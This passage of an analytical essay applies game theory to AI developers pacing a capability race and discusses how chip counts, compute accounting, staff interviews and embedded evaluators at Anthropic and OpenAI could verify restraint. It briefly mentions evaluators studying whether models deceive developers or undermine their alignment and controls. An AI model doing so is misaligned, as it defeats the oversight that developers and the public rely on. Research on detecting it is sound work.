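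Fudenberg and Koh then let the news arrive after a random delay. The news is always true, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped. Until it arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news is delayed. The delay therefore hurts the firm that stops first. Its technology stops improving, its rival takes some of its profit, and the danger continues until the rival learns that it has stopped.

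In a numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, and a firm's profit grows at rate 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at rate 0.25 with its rival's. Racing forever is worth 1.18 per unit of current profit, and stopping together is worth 10. If news of the stop takes one time unit on average to reach the rival, stopping first is worth about 4.7, so a firm would rather stop. If it takes 20 time units, stopping first is worth 1.07, less than racing forever.

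The two values are equal when news arrives at the rate

rα/(λ − α + β)

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 time units. If news is slower than that, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although there may be others in which they stop. If it is faster, both stop in finite time in every equilibrium. But each would still like the other to stop first, so they may go on too long while they wait. Under some further conditions on profits and risk, the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as news gets faster.

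Faster news can also do harm if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the firms can still agree to stop on the same date, because a firm would lose too much by waiting to see whether the other has stopped. With somewhat faster news, each would rather wait and see, and the agreement fails. A firm gains by stopping first and relying on the other to follow only when the average delay is below about 0.56 time units.

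### Late news and noisy news

In both papers, firms learn what their rivals have done late but accurately. A pacing firm never mistakes an honest rival for a cheat, so if the lag is short enough, the threatened race never happens. Green and Porter's firms see the market price without delay but can't tell from it whether a rival has cheated, so they fight price wars even when no one has.

Real AI developers probably face both problems. A rival that releases a surprisingly good model may have been racing, or may have had a good idea while pacing. If an honest developer looks like a racer in 2 percent of quarters (an invented figure), and one such quarter sets off a permanent race, there is a 55 percent chance that restraint will lapse by mistake within ten years. In the long run, a mistaken race is certain, and if every race carries a constant hazard, disaster is certain too.

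The developers could wait for more evidence before reacting, but this adds to the lag. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, they can keep pacing if they see each other's progress after 0.15 time units and respond immediately. If they wait another 0.1 time units for more evidence, a cheat has 0.25 time units before its rival's response begins to reach the market, and pacing fails. Noise therefore makes the tolerable lag shorter in practice than in Proposition 4.

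### Can a temporary race punish a cheat?

People seem to race when their opponents do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they were falling behind. Both of these findings come from exploratory analyses. There was no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. The risk was also private, unlike the shared disaster in the models.

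A price war works as a temporary punishment because firms can reduce their output again afterwards, but AI developers keep the capability they gain in a race. If two equally capable firms start at the safety threshold and race for a time T, they end up (1 − g)T above it. If they then pause, the danger lasts until safety catches up, which takes another (1 − g)T/g. When g is 0.5, the pause has to be as long as the race.

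The developers may not want to pause at all. With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.7, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that once two equally advanced firms are 0.035 above the threshold, they earn more by racing forever than by pausing. They reach that point after racing for 0.07 time units, or about 0.12 if the hazard is 0.9. A longer race meant as a temporary punishment would probably become permanent, since neither firm would gain from ending it.

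This makes the threat of a permanent race more believable than the threat of permanent punishment in Friedman's duopoly, where both firms would gain by forgiving the cheat. It also makes a mistake much harder to undo.

Fudenberg and Koh find a milder response when there is no lag. If one firm gets slightly ahead, its rival races to catch up while the leader slows down or pauses, and then both pace. The rival adds no danger while it is behind, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. If g is 0.5, a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 would lose that lead in 0.2 time units. This response resembles the lysine cartel's year-end purchases, which were also meant to avoid a price war.

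However, the leader has to be willing to wait. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the risk grows with distance above the threshold, racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while waiting for a rival that will keep racing after catching up is worth only 0.3396. The leader will therefore wait only if it trusts its rival to slow down once they are level. If it sees only released models, it will learn only after a delay whether the rival has slowed down.

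## Making training runs observable: what inspection would have to achieve

If inspectors had access to a developer's chips, records and staff, its rivals would not have to wait for its next release to learn whether it was keeping to the agreed pace. To support an agreement, this evidence has to arrive before a developer racing in secret gains much of a lead, and it must rarely incriminate an honest developer. It should also show which developer broke the agreement, so that the others need not punish everyone.

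*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) examine how governments could check each other's AI development. Both set a high standard, because the checks would have to work between states that distrust each other. Companies under a national law would probably be easier to inspect, and many of the same methods would apply to them.

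### Counting chips

Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from only a few manufacturers. A developer could declare how many it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the owners let inspectors in. Inspectors could visit less often if the chips reported their own location, but manufacturers would first have to make the chips more secure.

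A chip count is fairly accurate and shows who owns the chips. Inspectors can also compare it with the manufacturers' sales records, whereas the lysine producers had no outside record of each other's sales. Inspectors can make the count before a run starts, because the developer needs the chips first. But the count shows only how large a run could be. Harack and colleagues think that states can observe each other's investments in chips and power from outside, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are doing without the owner's cooperation.

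### Accounting for chip time

A data centre operator could keep a register of chip use to show that it is not training a large model. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Inspectors would confirm as many entries as they can, then check whether the unconfirmed chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

The share of chip-hours that inspectors have to account for depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^24 takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent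 of them to rule out such a run. The table gives the share for other cases.

| Largest permitted run | Share to account for, 10,000 chips | Share to account for, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 10^25 operations | 61% | 96.1% |
| 10^26 operations | None, since a month is too short | 61% |

A low limit is therefore hard to verify in a large data centre. The proposed limit is very low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would take about two years to complete a run of 10^24 operations.

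Inspectors could test the register by re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, though such a centre would be difficult to set up. If 300 entries were false and inspectors re-ran a random 1 percent of all jobs, they would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one false entry. Stigler used the same arithmetic for secret discounts. The 95 percent figure assumes that re-running a job always exposes a false entry.

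Other methods reveal less about a company's work. Inspectors could limit how much data passes in and out of a group of chips, so that it can serve an existing model but cannot efficiently take part in a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. A secure processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

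Monthly checks may also be too infrequent. At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so inspectors would often discover such a run only after it ended, though perhaps before the developer released the model. To catch a run in progress, they would need continuous access, which the treaty proposal would initially give them.

Even a perfect record of chip time would miss progress that comes from better methods. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Because better methods also drive progress, Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as large training runs, but research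 is harder to inspect because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

### Asking the staff

Employees know about plans and methods that a register of chip time would not show. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, because both have strong precedents and can cover many kinds of claims. Neither needs new technology. Information from employees may arrive before a run starts, if someone objects to the plan, or long after the run has ended.

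Nobody can put a reliable error rate on tips from employees, who may misunderstand a project or have a grudge against a manager. Inspectors can therefore best use a tip to decide which records to examine. The FBI had an insider in the lysine cartel, but it also videotaped the cartel's meetings.

### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can combine records, interviews and their own tests. In his September essay, Amodei called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). According to Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

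*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

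Anthropic had wider rights over METR's assessment of AI's contribution to Anthropic's research, published on November 5. METR disclosed that the company could redact any non-public information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Rivals might have learned more about pacing from this check than from anything else in the report, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

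Even with this access, METR could not measure the speed of progress precisely. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. If an agreement allowed capability to grow at up to 1.5 times its earlier rate, evaluators with this estimate could not tell whether Anthropic was within the limit. They could enforce a limit on chip-hours much more accurately, though that limit would restrain progress less directly.

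A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, repeating that the missing information could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could still share the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

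Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. METR works in a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR took no payment for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which supports Gyges's point about access.

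### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the main terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, each group gets the access that OpenAI considers necessary for the group's task. This may include source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

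A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

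Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI therefore has considerable control over evidence from interviews, although readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal.

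Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed but was still glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible groups. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's concern that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

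### Would a rival know about a withheld run?

Neither arrangement would reliably tell a rival that a company had held back a training run. METR's reports on Anthropic cover risks, incidents and safety practices. OpenAI's assessors examine alignment and safeguards, and METR's alignment work there covers a single run. A withheld run is also harder to confirm than a completed one, which evaluators can examine directly. To confirm that no run took place, they have to know what all the company's chips were doing.

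The Anthropic arrangement comes closer, because Amodei wants evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments. METR's team could ask whether Anthropic had started training its next model before the promised date. That date fits none of the redaction categories above, but Anthropic also describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. A monthly statement that no run above an agreed size had begun would do little to help a rival build better models, so the company would have less reason to suppress it.

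The reports would also have to come sooner. METR's November assessment appeared twelve weeks after its team arrived, and Apollo's pilot lasts four months. Anthropic has promised to delay its next model by at least six weeks, so a report on either timetable could appear after the delay had ended. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a lag can make pacing fail. METR designed its joint report on four companies to appear periodically instead of following product releases, which would help if the interval were short.

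Evaluators can check some claims against others. For its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR could compare a private version of the report with other internal data. Comparing different developers' reports would help less. In Awaya and Krishna's theory, firms tell the truth because their sales normally rise and fall together, but one developer's secret run would not appear in another's records. Comparing a developer's register with its chip suppliers' sales records and its employees' accounts would be more useful.

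### False alarms among five developers

Suppose inspectors check five developers every month, and each check has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly suggesting that an honest developer is racing. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year's 60 checks is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 percent. If any alarm made every developer race, as any low price starts a price war in Green and Porter's model, the agreement would probably fail within a year even if no developer had cheated.

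| What triggers a collective response | Chance of a false trigger in a year |
|---|---|
| One alarm in monthly checks | 70% |
| One alarm in quarterly checks | 33% |
| A monthly alarm that an independent second check confirms | 2.4% |

Quarterly checks raise fewer false alarms than monthly checks with the same error rate, but they give a developer racing in secret an extra month, on average, before the first check. Releasing news in batches involves the same trade-off. It is better to require a second check to confirm the violation, if that check can follow quickly. If each check independently catches 90 percent of real violations, both checks will catch 81 percent of them, and a developer that continues to race faces another pair of checks the next month.

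Suppose developers secretly race in one month out of a hundred. A single alarm would be correct only 31 percent of the time, but one confirmed by a second check would be correct 95 percent of the time. The second check has to use different evidence. If a data centre's power use has risen because it has more customers, a second inspector who looks at the same power readings will make the same mistake as the first.

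Inspections, unlike a market price, are specific to each developer, so the response can be too. After a confirmed alarm about one developer, the others could require it to pause while they keep pacing their own work. A false alarm would then delay one developer instead of starting a race that nobody could easily reverse.

### Whether states can see enough to deter each other

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance disables the rival's project through sabotage, such as a cyberattack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states cannot observe each other well enough for this kind of deterrence to be safe.

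One reason is that chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials because it needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to interpret, and they have many laboratories to watch. Spying on a rival's progress can look like, or become, an attempt to steal its methods. In the commentary's hypothetical example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a race. The opposite error is to overlook a new kind of model until it is too late.

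A state that plans to sabotage a rival's project has to act before the rival succeeds, so it may not have time for a second check. If its evidence were as good as the monthly checks in the example, and races were as rare, it would be wrong about two times in three when it acted on a single alarm.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize part of the problem. They want states to develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and they expect AI to help with verification later. AI Frontiers replies that those tools may come too late, but agrees that more indicators and clear thresholds for action would make deterrence more stable.

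Sabotage doesn't have to be certain to deter a state from racing. Even a 50 percent chance of losing its data centres might be enough. But the threat works only if the state is safer when it keeps to the agreement. If it faced a 40 percent chance of sabotage even then, racing would add only 10 percentage points to the risk, and the threat would do little to deter it, however much damage the sabotage would cause.

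Cooperation is a more promising answer. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that includes challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to see a suspicious site. Such an inspection could serve as the second check before either state did anything irreversible. But both governments would have to agree to let inspectors in, and deterrence by sabotage was meant to work without that agreement.

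### What rivals may lawfully tell each other

Competition authorities distrust exchanges of information between rivals because a cartel needs recent figures for each firm to police its members. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that exchanging price information is not automatically illegal, and that its effect depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an exchange that gave tractor makers in Britain detailed figures on each other's sales, although it had not found that they fixed prices.

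Sharing older and less specific information carries less antitrust risk. Until 2023, American antitrust guidelines for health care, which other industries also followed, protected some surveys of prices and costs if an outsider ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed to each published figure. A pacing agreement needs recent information about a named developer, which is almost the opposite.

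An independent evaluator could reduce the conflict by keeping the details confidential and telling the other developers only whether each one had complied. But this would not make the agreement lawful. If a court regarded a joint slowdown as a restriction of output, the evaluator's reports would help prove the developers had carried it out, much as the lysine producers' spreadsheets helped prove their cartel. A law that set the limit and required the inspections would avoid most of this risk, because the developers would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with each other.
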